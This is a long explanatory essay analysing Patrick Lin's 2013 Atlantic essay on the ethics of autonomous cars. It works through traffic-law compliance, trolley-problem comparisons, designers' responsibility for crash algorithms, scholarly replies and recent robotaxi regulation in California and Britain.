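# Patrick Lin's 2013 Atlantic essay "The Ethics of Autonomous Cars"

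## What the essay says and when it appeared

The Atlantic published "The Ethics of Autonomous Cars", an essay by the philosopher Patrick Lin, in October 2013. Autonomous cars are cars driven by software, and Lin also calls them "self-driving", "driverless" and "robot" cars, using the terms interchangeably. He argues that their makers cannot simply program them to obey the law and avoid crashes, because some crashes are unavoidable. In these, every action open to the car carries a serious risk of harming someone, and the makers have to decide beforehand what the car will do.

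Lin (2016) lists the essay as his own in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, a book chapter that reuses several of its passages, and gives a web address from October 2013. Slaw's *Can a Self-Driving, Autonomous Car Really React in an Accident?*, a column for lawyers, gives the same month. The copy on the website of Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society has Bryant Walker Smith's byline, which can cause confusion about who wrote the essay. Smith, a lawyer and civil engineer who was then a fellow at the law school, only cross-posted it, and Lin cites him by name in the text.

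### Lin and his subject in 2013

Lin was an associate professor of philosophy at California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo, where he directed the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group. He had studied the ethics of military robots before turning to cars, co-writing a 2008 report funded by the US Office of Naval Research. He was also lead editor of the 2012 book *Robot Ethics*. The biography under his July 2013 Wired essay, *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think*, also lists him as a visiting associate professor at Stanford's School of Engineering and an affiliate scholar at the law school's Center for Internet and Society. In the abstract of a talk, *Ethics and Autonomous Cars*, Lin mentions a year of research at the two Stanford schools and meetings with Google, Tesla, Daimler, Nissan, Bosch and the insurer State Farm. The abstract is undated,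 so some of those meetings may have taken place after the Atlantic essay appeared.

No robotaxis (autonomous cars that carry paying passengers with no driver on board) were in service in 2013. Autonomous cars were still prototypes, and Google's were the most advanced. In 2012, Google reported in *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels* that its cars had covered 300,000 miles, with about a dozen on the road at any time and a staff member always in the driver's seat. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, put the total at 435,000 miles by April 2013. By September it was more than 500,000, according to Popular Science's *Google's Self-Driving Cars*.

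Test drivers stepped in during those miles to prevent hazards, and the software mostly drove on freeways. Anthony Levandowski, the project's business lead, still drove on residential and surface streets himself, Popular Science reported, and he took the wheel for the tricky freeway interchanges on the San Mateo Bridge. He had his hands on the wheel for 14 minutes of an hour-long commute. On average, the software went 36,000 miles before it made a mistake serious enough to need a human. The total mileage was also too small to show that the cars were safe. Goodall repeats Smith's calculation that a car would have to drive 725,000 representative miles without a crash or human help before anyone could say with 99% confidence that it crashed less often than a person does. For fatal crashes, the figure was 300 million miles.

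In May 2013 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, advised states to allow self-driving cars only for testing. Its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* divided automation into levels from 0 to 4. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road but must be available to take over, with a comfortable amount of warning. At Level 4 the car handles the whole trip. The U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement of the policy gave the Google car as an example of Level 3. NHTSA knew of no Level 4 system, and of no prototype that could use public roads without a driver ready at the wheel. Few states had any law on the matter. *Recent Developments in Self-Driving Vehicles*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, listed three that expressly allowed self-driving vehicles (Nevada, California and Florida), plus the District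 of Columbia.

Lin had ridden in a Google car at a Stanford conference that summer. During the ride, the car alerted its human driver to take back the wheel because that model could not merge lanes. "No car is truly autonomous yet," he wrote in Wired. His claims about crash choices are therefore forecasts about machines that nobody had built.

### Law and ethics

Lin opens with the example of a small branch sticking out onto a highway. A human driver would drift over the double yellow line to go around it, but a car programmed never to cross that line might stop dead and cause a crash with the drivers behind. He then asks whether we should trust robotic cars just because they are programmed to obey the law and avoid crashes.

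Lin then turns to licensing. He thinks it could be justified to make an autonomous car pass a harder test than a teenager has to, though some commentators thought this unfair. A standard driving test lasts about 40 minutes and covers few of the situations a driver will meet. We let people pass it because we presume that they can use judgment in the rest. We have no basis yet for presuming this of a car, and Lin expected that establishing one would take "quite some time".

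Lin finds existing law of little help. Following Smith, he says that autonomous cars were probably legal in the United States, but only because nobody had prohibited them. He borrows Smith's comparison with a time machine. A woman who travels into the past breaks no law, since no law covers time travel, but her trip may still be wrong if it harms people or leads to their never being born. Some illegal acts also hardly seem unethical, such as jaywalking across an empty street or speeding in an emergency. A car that strictly followed every regulation might not drive itself in broad daylight because of a broken headlight.

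Lin saw an opportunity in how little law there was on autonomous cars. Legislators could think through the ethics before writing the rules, which he thought was better than waiting for a "public backlash in national news".

### The trolley problem

Midway through the essay, Lin brings in the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments about whether to cause one death to prevent several. He credits it to the philosophers Philippa Foot, who introduced it in a 1967 article on abortion, and Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named it in 1976.

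In the version Lin tells first, a runaway train is about to kill five people, and you are standing next to a switch that would send it onto a sidetrack, where it would kill one person. If only the number of deaths matters, you should obviously throw the switch. Lin hesitates because of the distinction between killing and letting die. If you throw the switch, you cause someone's death, whereas if you leave it alone, five people die because of events that you did not start and are not responsible for. Killing seems worse than letting die, although Lin does not claim that it is so much worse that you should let the five die.

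In the second version, you can save the five only by pushing or dropping a very large man onto the tracks, where his body would derail the train. One person would still die to save five, but many people who would throw the switch will not push the man. Lin attributes this to the distinction between intended and foreseen harm. Your plan fails if the large man rolls clear, because you needed the train to hit him, whereas if the person on the sidetrack jumps clear, your plan still works and nobody dies.

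Lin needs both distinctions because neither covers both cases. Throwing the switch and pushing the man both kill someone, so the distinction between killing and letting die cannot explain why pushing seems worse. The distinction between intended and foreseen harm can explain that, but it gives no reason to leave the switch alone. Philosophers dispute both distinctions. In the 2016 chapter, Lin acknowledges that they have not agreed on whether killing is worse than letting die, and says he needs only the weaker claim that it is reasonable to think so.

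It is less clear how this applies to a car. Lin's bystander has nothing to do with the train until he touches the switch. Foot's original case was about the driver of a runaway tram, who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. A car's software is much closer to that driver, because it already controls the vehicle. If the tram hits the five, it seems odd to say that its driver merely let them die. The essay does not discuss this. Lin uses the two distinctions only to show that counting deaths leaves something out, and he mentions that driverless trains already run in cities such as London, Paris and Tokyo and might someday face the choice. In 2016 he returned to the question with a case that does fit the bystander's position. A person driving by hand is about to run over five pedestrians, and the car's crash-avoidance system seizes control and swerves into one. Lin suggests that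 the manufacturer has then killed one person, whereas it would have let five die if the system had not intervened.

### What programmers have to decide

Lin then argues that we may forgive a driver who swerves the wrong way in a split second, but that software designers "have the time to get it right" and so bear more responsibility for a bad outcome. He makes this point twice, once in general terms and once in terms of premeditated and reflexive acts.

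Lin anticipates the objection that a real car will almost never face a trolley problem. He replies that programmers must decide what the car should do even if no driver ever has to, because they have to give it instructions for every situation they can foresee and general principles for those they cannot.

Lin also gives a more ordinary example, which gets less attention than the trolley problem but is probably better evidence that cars face tradeoffs at all. An animal runs in front of the car, which could brake gently or hard, carry on, or swerve to either side. The right response depends on whether the road is slippery, what is to the left and right, how close the car behind is, and how big the animal is, since hitting a cow is far more dangerous to the people in the car than hitting a raccoon. It may also depend on who those people are.

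### The closing questions

The trolley problem and the discussion of programmers take up well under half of the essay. Much of the rest lists further problems, which Lin mostly leaves open.

Lin begins with the idea that someone who buys a car may expect that it "owes allegiance" to its owner and will put the owner's life ahead of a stranger's. He thinks a city bus or a fire truck might have no such duty, and that some vehicles might even have to sacrifice themselves and their occupants.

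On insurance, Lin reports the view that very safe cars would leave insurers with almost nothing to insure, but he says the opposite could happen because hackers could get into cars that share a network and cause "mega-accidents", like the stock market's flash crash of 2010. He also discusses hacking as a form of abuse. If the police or a rental company can take control of a car remotely, a carjacker may learn to do it too, and somebody has to decide whether a car under attack should speed off, call the police or stay put to preserve evidence.

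Other drivers might exploit a cautious car by cutting in front of it, knowing that it will slow down, or might lose their tempers with it. Passengers might drink more if the car can take them home. A car with constant GPS tracking and many apps also collects a lot of personal information. When Lin reused the list in 2016, he added some stranger items, including cities that depend on income from traffic fines and patients who depend on organs from crash victims.

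### The main claims

Without the examples, the argument comes down to six propositions:

1. A car that always obeys traffic law and always tries to avoid hitting what is in front of it will sometimes drive dangerously.
2. Regulators may have good reason to set autonomous cars a stricter test than human learners.
3. Law and ethics can diverge, so lawmakers should think through the ethics of these cars before they write the rules.
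4. Programmers must decide in advance how a car behaves when harm is unavoidable, however rarely that happens.
5. Counting lives is not enough to make that decision well.
6. Designers have time to think, and therefore bear more responsibility for a crash choice than a driver who reacts by instinct (the premeditation argument).

A reader can accept some of these and reject others. For example, someone could agree that designers carry extra responsibility and conclude that they should never program a car to pick a victim.

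Lin recommends no rule for choosing victims. He asks whether it is better to save an adult or a child, and whether it matters if there are two adults, or three, or ten, but he does not answer. He hopes that the software would choose "the lesser evil" but does not say which evil that is. He comes closest to a preference when he remarks that a baby on board "might" be a reason to give the occupants more protection. In 2016, he told readers that he would mainly raise questions and did not presume to have definitive answers.

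## Is obeying traffic law enough? The branch and the double yellow line

In Lin's opening example, a self-driving car stops for a branch because it may not cross a double yellow line, and the drivers behind run into it. Nothing is coming the other way, so the car could safely go around the branch without having to choose whom to harm.

### The crash in numbers

Lin gives no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), both can brake at 8 m/s², and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. Each car needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 m to stop once it starts braking, and the driver behind covers another 20 × 1.5 = 30 m before braking.

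If the gap between the cars is 25 m, the driver behind has 50 m of road before reaching the stopped car, because the front car covered another 25 m while braking. The driver behind travels 30 m while reacting, which leaves 20 m for braking, and hits the front car at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 20), or about 9 m/s (20 mph). With a gap of 30 m, the driver behind stops just as the car reaches the one in front. The braking distances cancel out, so the driver behind can stop in time only if the gap is at least as long as the distance covered while reacting.

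Changing the assumptions changes the result quite a lot. In every row below, the driver behind brakes at 8 m/s².

| Gap | Reaction time | Front car brakes at | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 1.5 s | 8 m/s² | 9 m/s |
| 30 m | 1.5 s | 8 m/s² | no impact |
| 30 m | 2 s | 8 m/s² | 13 m/s |
| 25 m | 1.5 s | 4 m/s² | no impact |

The third row matters because drivers don't expect a car to stop on an open highway for a small branch, and they react more slowly when surprised. The last row is a problem for Lin's example, because a car that sees the branch early enough to brake gently can obey the rule about the line without causing the crash. The collision he describes requires late, hard braking as well as strict obedience.

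If the driver behind hits Lin's car, the car might carry some of the blame even though it obeyed the rule about the line. The driver behind, at a gap of 25 m, has left too little room to react, and the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model that US states adapt for their own traffic laws, forbids following more closely than is "reasonable and prudent". Florida courts also presume that the rear driver in a rear-end collision was negligent. But *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) cites a Florida appeals case, *Tozier v. Jarvis*, in which the judges said that an unexpected stop by the car in front can rebut that presumption. Even if the driver behind carries all the blame, Lin's car has still caused a crash that an ordinary driver would have avoided.

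### Lin's case against relying on the law

The Atlantic essay makes two complaints about the law, and they have aged differently. The first is that few laws covered autonomous cars, which Smith's time machine example illustrates. If the cars were legal in 2013 only because nobody had banned them, their legality was no evidence that anyone had judged them safe or right.

Lin's other complaint is that obeying existing law can be the wrong choice, as with the emergency speeder and the broken headlight. The branch is another example, since rules about yellow lines are much older than autonomous cars. It also illustrates his doubts about the driving test, which can show that a learner knows the rule about the line but not how the learner will respond to a branch.

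### The line as a rule or as a cost

J. Christian Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, has worked on this problem for years. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a case very close to Lin's: a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder meets an obstacle that blocks its lane. The software steers by looking for the path with the lowest total cost, J:

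J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(i+1) − δ(i)|

Here e(i) is how far the car is from its desired path at moment i, and δ(i) is its steering angle. The engineers choose the weights C₁ and C₂. A large C₂ keeps the steering gentle but lets the car drift a little from the path.

Programmers can add a yellow line to this calculation as a hard constraint, which rules out every path that crosses it, or they can assign a penalty to crossing it. With hard constraints on both edges of the lane, the simulated car braked to a stop behind the obstacle. Gerdes and Thornton comment that this might be safest for that one car, but the car and the obstacle then form a larger obstacle for everyone behind. With penalties instead, the car could pass on the left in a passing zone, while a hard constraint against hitting other vehicles kept it out of the way of oncoming traffic. It could also use the shoulder if the opposite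 lane was too dangerous. Gerdes and Thornton advise against setting a low penalty for crossing the line where the car cannot see far enough ahead.

A car programmed never to cross a double yellow line will wait behind the branch for as long as it blocks the lane. If the software instead weighs a penalty for crossing against the delay, someone at the company has in effect decided how long a wait justifies crossing. Lin thought programmers would have to make value judgments like this one, which arises without a trolley-style dilemma.

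Gerdes and Thornton favoured having the car weigh traffic laws against other goals while treating collision avoidance as a hard rule, mainly because human drivers already behave this way. People cross a double yellow line to get past a double-parked car, and they drive a few miles per hour over the limit without expecting a ticket. Google's cars at first had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other cars to stop fully and the human drivers kept rolling through. Still, Gerdes and Thornton found the idea of programming a car to bend the law systematically "somewhat unsettling".

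### The reply from Gerdes and Ford

By 2022 Gerdes had become stricter about obedience. He and collaborators at Ford argue that Lin's conflict between law and good driving mostly disappears once we recognise that the law includes more than the traffic code (D'Amato et al.). Courts also recognise a defence of necessity, in which a driver admits breaking a rule but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. Under Florida's jury instructions, the danger must be real and imminent, the driver must not have caused it intentionally, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done.

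*People v. Morris* (1987), a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, deals directly with Lin's example of speeding in an emergency. The judge wrote that a citizen need not "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Drivers also have a legal duty to take reasonable care towards other road users, which goes beyond the code's specific rules, so a driver who follows every rule can still be negligent. For example, California's jury instructions include a duty to swerve as well as brake if that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision.

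From this D'Amato and colleagues derive a narrow permission. Software may break the traffic code only when all of these hold:

- a collision is imminent;
- no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it;
- obeying the code would do greater harm;
- breaking it would not breach the car's duty of care to another road user.

In their example, a pedestrian steps in front of the car on a road with a double yellow line. If braking alone will not prevent the collision and the opposite lane is empty, the car may cross the line and then return. If someone is coming the other way, it must stay on its side and brake as hard as it can.

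In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes likewise argues that a car that crosses the line to avoid a cyclist may have violated the traffic code but has not broken the law. He rejects "naturalistic driving", the idea that autonomous cars should speed because people do. D'Amato and colleagues also give a political reason for strict obedience. If autonomous cars reliably obey the code, legislators can change how the cars drive by changing the code, whereas human drivers may ignore the change.

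This permission fits the branch less well than it fits the pedestrian. Lin's car can lawfully avoid the branch by braking, so it needs to cross the line only if the software predicts that the car behind will be unable to stop. In the illustration above, the car would go around the branch when the gap behind it is 25 m and stop when the gap is 30 m. This is defensible, but people don't drive this way, and it leaves the careful driver at 30 m stuck behind a stationary car.

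D'Amato and colleagues have a separate principle that suits the branch better. Where a traffic rule needs interpretation, the software may choose a manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, provided the risk is not unreasonable. If the code lets drivers cross into the opposite lane to avoid an obstruction, the car may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and go around it when the way is clear. But where a rule is explicit and no collision is imminent, the car must obey. Whether the car may cross the double yellow line to pass the branch therefore depends on the wording of the local code.

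### Obstructions in traffic codes

Lin's manoeuvre is legal in Florida. The state's rule on no-passing zones lets a driver "safely and briefly" drive left of the centre to avoid an obstruction, but only as far as necessary (FindLaw, *§ 316.0875. No-passing zones*). A city code in Kansas also lifts its prohibition when an obstruction makes it necessary to drive left of the centre (Code Publishing, *No-Passing Zones*). The driver must then yield to oncoming vehicles that are close enough to be an immediate hazard (Code Publishing, *Driving on Right Side of Roadway; Overtaking and Passing; Use of Roadway*).

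California's rule is stricter. In the *California Driver's Handbook*, the Department of Motor Vehicles tells drivers to stay to the right of double solid yellow lines, with a few exceptions. The exception closest to Lin's case applies when a driver's side of the road is closed or blocked and the driver is following construction or other signs, which a fallen branch does not have.

D'Amato and colleagues also rely on *Leming v. State* (2016), in which Judge Yeary of the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals wrote that leaving a lane is no offence if it is prudent to do so to avoid "an unexpected fallen branch" or a stray cyclist. The case is weaker support than it looks, because it concerned whether police could stop a Jeep that was swerving in its lane, and the lines were broken white ones between lanes going the same way. The driver was found to be intoxicated. Only four judges backed that part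 of the opinion, so it did not bind lower courts, as the state prosecutors' association (TDCAA) explains in its *Case Summaries*. In November 2022 the same court settled the matter in *State v. Hardin*, holding that failing to keep to a single lane is an offence only if it is unsafe, according to the association's summary (TDCAA 2022). That makes it easier to leave a lane in Texas to avoid a branch, but it does not settle what a driver may do at a double yellow line.

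### How much of Lin's argument survives

Gerdes and his co-authors have a good answer to Lin's statement that good judgment "could compel us to act illegally". In Florida, going around the branch is legal, and Lin does not consider such exceptions in his essay. But he was criticizing a car that would "slavishly follow the law", and nobody in this exchange defends one. Lin and Gerdes agree that a car with an absolute rule against crossing the line is badly designed, but they disagree about where its designers should look for a better approach.

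Even on that question, the law is not enough. *Morris* suggests that a court might excuse a driver who speeds to a hospital, but D'Amato and colleagues allow a car to break traffic law only when a collision is imminent. A car built to their principles would keep to the speed limit with a bleeding passenger on board. They also discuss a car that created the emergency itself and so might lose the defence of necessity. Here they put ethics ahead of the law, writing that the car should still avoid hurting people because that is the ethical outcome.

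An engineer also has to convert "reasonable and prudent" into a following distance in metres, and D'Amato and colleagues accept that this takes human judgment. Case law gives only partial help, because few traffic violations reach a state appeals court, whose rulings hold only in that state.

The problem of the broken headlight also remains, since no collision is imminent and the rule is explicit. D'Amato and colleagues would have the developer obey the rule and raise it with regulators. That seems tolerable for a company that can send the car to a depot, and Lin himself wanted lawmakers to fix bad rules before the cars arrived. It is more annoying for a private owner stranded in daylight by a broken headlight, though hardly a serious moral problem.

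### Robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

Later incidents with robotaxis lend some support to Lin's worry about stopped cars. Wilson (2026), in *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'*, describes a video that a woman posted that May while stuck behind two cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project. She sat through ten green lights, with a line of cars behind her, before calling the emergency number. According to the headline, the wait was 50 minutes. In Nashville, a police officer moved a Waymo that was blocking a downtown intersection, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

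NBC Palm Springs' *Robotaxis Can't Run from the Law* (2026) mentions a string of incidents in Northern California in which robotaxis stalled in busy intersections and obstructed emergency vehicles. In September 2026, the San Diego City Council called for more safeguards after months of headlines about driverless taxis impeding first responders (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026).

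These incidents show that a stationary car can be a hazard, as Lin argues, but they are poor evidence for his other claim, that obeying traffic law is to blame. No traffic law requires a car to sit through ten green lights, so something else must have gone wrong.

Robotaxis have also broken traffic laws when no obstacle, such as Lin's branch, gave them a reason to. In September 2025 a police officer in San Bruno, California, watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn, according to AutoSpies (2026). The Verge reports multiple safety investigations involving robotaxis, and lists running red lights and failing to stop for school buses among the violations for which California police can now cite robotaxi companies. Lin did not foresee this. His essay treats obeying the law as the easy part of the programming and judgment as the hard part. Drivers must stop for a school bus because children may be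 crossing, so a car that drives past one fails at both obedience and judgment.

### What California and Britain ask of driverless cars

The San Bruno officer could not write a ticket because California's rules on moving violations applied only to human drivers. Police could cite a driverless car only for parking violations. Since July 1, 2026, the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) has allowed an officer who sees an apparent violation to issue a notice to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. The memo sets no fine. According to The Washington Times (2026), the DMV investigates and may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company does not fix the problem.

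The notices are part of a larger set of rules that the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency zone, companies have two minutes to direct their cars out of it.

California addresses Lin's question about the driving test in the same rules. Before a company can apply to deploy ordinary-sized autonomous cars commercially, it must test them for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. It must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. These requirements go far beyond the 40-minute test a teenager takes, as Lin thought they might have to. But the required mileage is far below the 725,000 miles in Smith's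 calculation, so it can only supplement the safety case.

If regulators counted only violations, companies would have a reason to build the car in Lin's example, which never crosses the line and so never gets a notice. California partly guards against this by also requiring companies to report when a car brakes hard or becomes immobilised, both of which Lin's car would do.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a human benchmark instead. The government must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher bar than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The benchmark also suits the branch case, since a careful and competent driver would slow down, check that nothing was coming and go around.

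## Must a car be programmed to choose whom it hits? The adult and the child

A car can go around a branch without hurting anyone. Lin asks the harder question of what it should do when every option may hurt someone, and whether it should then save an adult or a child. He argues that programmers have to face this question, starting from the fact that the software will do something in an unavoidable crash whether or not anyone planned it. Its designers are responsible for what it does, according to the premeditation argument, because they have time to think. Lin adds that counting lives is not enough to decide what the software should do.

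A car that only brakes would still fit this argument, because its designers could take responsibility for it without ranking one life above another. Lin therefore needs to show that braking is sometimes the wrong response.

### Braking and handing back control

In the 2016 chapter, Lin argues that neither braking nor returning control to a human will always be enough. On a wet road or with a tailgater behind, steering around an obstacle, or driving over a small one, may be safer than braking hard. A robotaxi has no driver to take control, and in other cars the handover takes too long. Lin cites simulator experiments in which distracted drivers needed up to 40 seconds to understand the situation around them, while a typical accident calls for a reaction within one or two seconds.

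He also expands the Atlantic essay's example of an animal in the road. He cites estimates that deer cause more than a million car accidents a year in the United States. Swerving right may put the car in a ditch or into a tree, and swerving left may cause a head-on collision. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give each outcome, and Lin points out that science and engineering can't settle this. The argument is good, and it doesn't depend on a choice between two deaths.

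Lin considers the reply that braking would work in most emergencies, even if it made a few worse. He answers only with a warning about "morality by math". But a company that chose simple braking because it would save the most people overall would have a serious reason, and Lin does not show that the choice would be wrong.

### The girl and the grandmother

The chapter replaces the adult and the child with an eight-year-old girl and an 80-year-old grandmother. The car can swerve left and kill the girl, swerve right and kill the grandmother, or go straight and kill both. Many people would spare the girl because she has more of her life ahead of her. Lin replies that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers commits its more than 430,000 members not to discriminate by age, race or disability.

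Not swerving would avoid discrimination, but both people would die. The car could also choose at random. Lin finds this troubling too, because it leaves a life to chance when there may be reasons to prefer one person. This objection seems too quick. If age is not a legitimate reason, as he has just argued, it is hard to see what other reasons remain, and a coin toss is a fair way to decide between two people with equal claims.

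Lin's example of two motorcyclists is better evidence that counting lives is not enough. The car must hit one of them, and only one is wearing a helmet. A car that minimises expected deaths will hit the rider with the helmet, because he is more likely to survive. That penalises him for being careful and gives other riders a reason not to wear helmets.

### The premeditation argument

Lin notes that a startled driver who swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family will probably not be prosecuted for that alone, but a programmer cannot use panic as a defense. In one example, an autonomous car is waiting for children to cross at an intersection when a truck is about to hit it from behind. The software moves the car out of the way to spare its passenger a minor injury, and the truck drives on and kills two of the children. Lin writes that this could amount to "premeditated homicide" if the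 programmer did it deliberately, and to "gross negligence" if she never thought of it.

The charge of homicide is overstated. A designer has much more time than a driver but knows much less about the particular crash, since she cannot know who will be on the road. She picks a rule for thousands of encounters and, like an engineer designing a road junction, foresees that a few will end badly. In Lin's own terms, this harm is foreseen but not intended. Negligence is a better charge because it depends on whether a careful designer would have thought of the children and tested for them.

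### Driver, bystander or designer

In the Atlantic essay, the reader stands beside the switch, whereas in Foot's original case the person choosing is driving the tram. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, explains why this matters. On Foot's view, the driver will kill either one person or five, and the duty not to kill five is stronger. She contrasts him with a surgeon who must not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, because doing nothing would let five people die, which is not as bad as killing one.

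Software that steers a car is in the driver's position, so the distinction between killing and letting die gives it no reason to go straight and hit five people. Lin's hesitation about throwing the switch therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary crash.

The distinction also matters when the danger comes from somewhere else, as it does with Lin's truck. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An autonomous car could brake and let him hit the crowd, or accelerate into him, killing him and saving them. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, even though more people will die.

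The people who design the car are neither drivers nor bystanders. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, list three differences between their task and a trolley problem:

- One person has to decide about the trolley on the spot, while many people decide about the car in advance, including engineers, lawyers and ordinary citizens.
- Trolley cases leave out moral and legal responsibility, which car designers cannot ignore.
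- The person at the switch knows exactly what will happen, while the car has only estimates.

Lin could accept the point about timing, since his premeditation argument depends on it. Nyholm and Smids accept his case that cars need programming for unavoidable crashes, but they reject the idea that the trolley literature is a good guide to that programming. They also note that minimising expected deaths may seem more reasonable as a policy chosen in advance than as a standard for judging a driver after an emergency. When the designers decide, nobody is in danger yet, and any of us might later be the pedestrian or the passenger.

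### Does it matter that these cases are rare?

In the Atlantic essay, Lin replied that programmers must decide what the car should do even if the situation never comes up. In 2016 he added a comparison with scientists who send spiders into space to see how weightlessness affects their webs. The experiment isn't flawed just because spiders don't live in space. He returned to the subject in a 2017 article for Forbes, "Robot Cars and Fake Ethical Dilemmas". Roff (2018) reports in *The folly of trolleys* that Lin defended trolley cases as a way to test whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die.

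Keeling makes a similar defence using the ideal gas law, which describes gases whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law still helps to predict how real gases behave. He uses this comparison to answer the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who doubts that a car could be in a trolley case at all. Himmelreich argues that a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face a dilemma, while a faster one probably lacks the control to choose. Keeling disagrees, but he says that even if Himmelreich is right, an imaginary case can show which features of an action matter morally.

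This is a good defence of thought experiments, but Lin also claimed that programmers have to give the car instructions for these situations. Rarity matters to that claim, because time and training data devoted to very rare crashes can't go to common ones.

### Uncertainty, risk and training

Roff expected autonomous cars to use a method called a partially observable Markov decision process. The car cannot observe the true state of the road with certainty, so it uses its sensor data to assign a probability to each possible state. These probabilities make up its belief. A rule called a policy selects an action based on that belief. The state of the road then changes, and the car updates its belief and acts again. Training adjusts the policy to earn as much reward as possible over time.

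On this view, the car doesn't choose at a single moment. If it sees a child near the road, it can slow down a little, look again and slow down more. To teach it the right answer to a trolley case, engineers would have to train it on hundreds or thousands of examples labeled with the right outcome, and philosophers don't agree on what that outcome is.

But engineers still have to choose the rewards. Roff says this too, and wants them to be open about how they trade one goal against another. If the software loses more reward for hitting a pedestrian than for hitting a parked car, somebody has made a value judgment, though not about any particular crash.

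Goodall also wants to replace trolley problems with risk management, in which the software multiplies the probability of each bad outcome by its severity and compares the totals. He gives an example from a patent in which an autonomous car travelling between a large truck and a small car moves slightly closer to the small car, because hitting it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have a few more crashes, without having been consulted. Lin could use this example, because it shows software distributing danger between people on an ordinary drive.

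Keeling's reply to the objection about uncertainty is that trolley cases help with only one part of the calculation. In standard decision theory, a car should choose the action, a, with the highest expected value:

EV(a) = Σ cr(ω) × u(a, ω)

Here ω is one way the world might be (the child steps out, or she doesn't), cr(ω) is the probability the car assigns to it, and u(a, ω) is how good or bad the result of action a would be. The probabilities come from sensors and statistics. Trolley cases can help people decide what should count in u, such as whether it matters that the car killed someone rather than let them die. Keeling concedes that these cases cannot serve as instructions for the car, which may be unable to determine even how many people are in danger.

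As far as programmers are concerned, I think Basl and Behrends make the better objection in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*.

They note that autonomous cars rely on machine learning, so programmers influence what a car does mainly by choosing its training examples. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants half of the training data to be accidents. The other replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving and so cause more accidents and deaths. If she is right, the programmers should leave the accidents out, even if the car then occasionally hits five people when it could have hit one.

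Lin was therefore wrong to say that programmers must instruct the car for every situation they can foresee. Sometimes they may have good reason not to, although they are responsible for that decision too. Basl and Behrends are less fair when they cite the Atlantic essay as an example of "Trolley Optimism", the view that designers should find the right answer to a trolley case and make the car copy it, because Lin gives no such answer. Philosophers still disagree about how useful the comparison with trolley cases is, as Nyholm (2023) notes in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*.

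### A child, a cyclist and Gerdes's rule

Suppose a child runs out in front of an autonomous car while a cyclist is in the next lane. The car can brake and stay in its lane, or it can swerve, which would spare the child but risk hitting the cyclist.

| Action | Chance of a collision | Risk of death if hit | Overall risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 50% (child) | 10% | 5% |
| Swerve | 20% (cyclist) | 40% | 8% |
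| Swerve when the cyclist is further away | 10% (cyclist) | 40% | 4% |

A car that minimises expected deaths will brake if the cyclist's chance of being hit is 20%, and swerve if it is 10%. The decision changes at 12.5%, so the software would need to estimate that chance precisely in a fraction of a second. Swerving also moves the danger from the child to someone who had nothing to do with the emergency.

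In the Stanford HAI interview, Gerdes says that the car should do everything physically possible to avoid hitting the person who created the conflict, "without dragging anybody else into it", so it brakes in both versions. He argues that people who follow the rules of the road should be able to expect safety, and that nobody can reliably calculate the outcome of a crash in time. Lawlor also concludes in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2022) that a car should not swerve if that puts others at risk, even if it would be right to divert the trolley.

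If swerving carries a 4% risk of death and braking 5%, the rule of always braking means one more death in every hundred such emergencies. The rule is even harder to defend when the risk to the bystander is tiny. If the cyclist had only a 1% chance of being hit, swerving would carry a 0.4% risk of death, less than a tenth of the risk from braking. Nyholm and Smids suggest that many people would accept a 1% risk of death for a pedestrian if it saved five passengers. Since the duty of care requires only reasonable care, a court might allow the swerve, but then an engineer would need to know how much risk is reasonable.

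The rule also doesn't cover every unavoidable crash. Gerdes acknowledges that a mechanical failure or a sinkhole can cause a collision without anyone breaching a duty to the car. If the brakes fail while the girl and the grandmother are both crossing legally, neither created the conflict.

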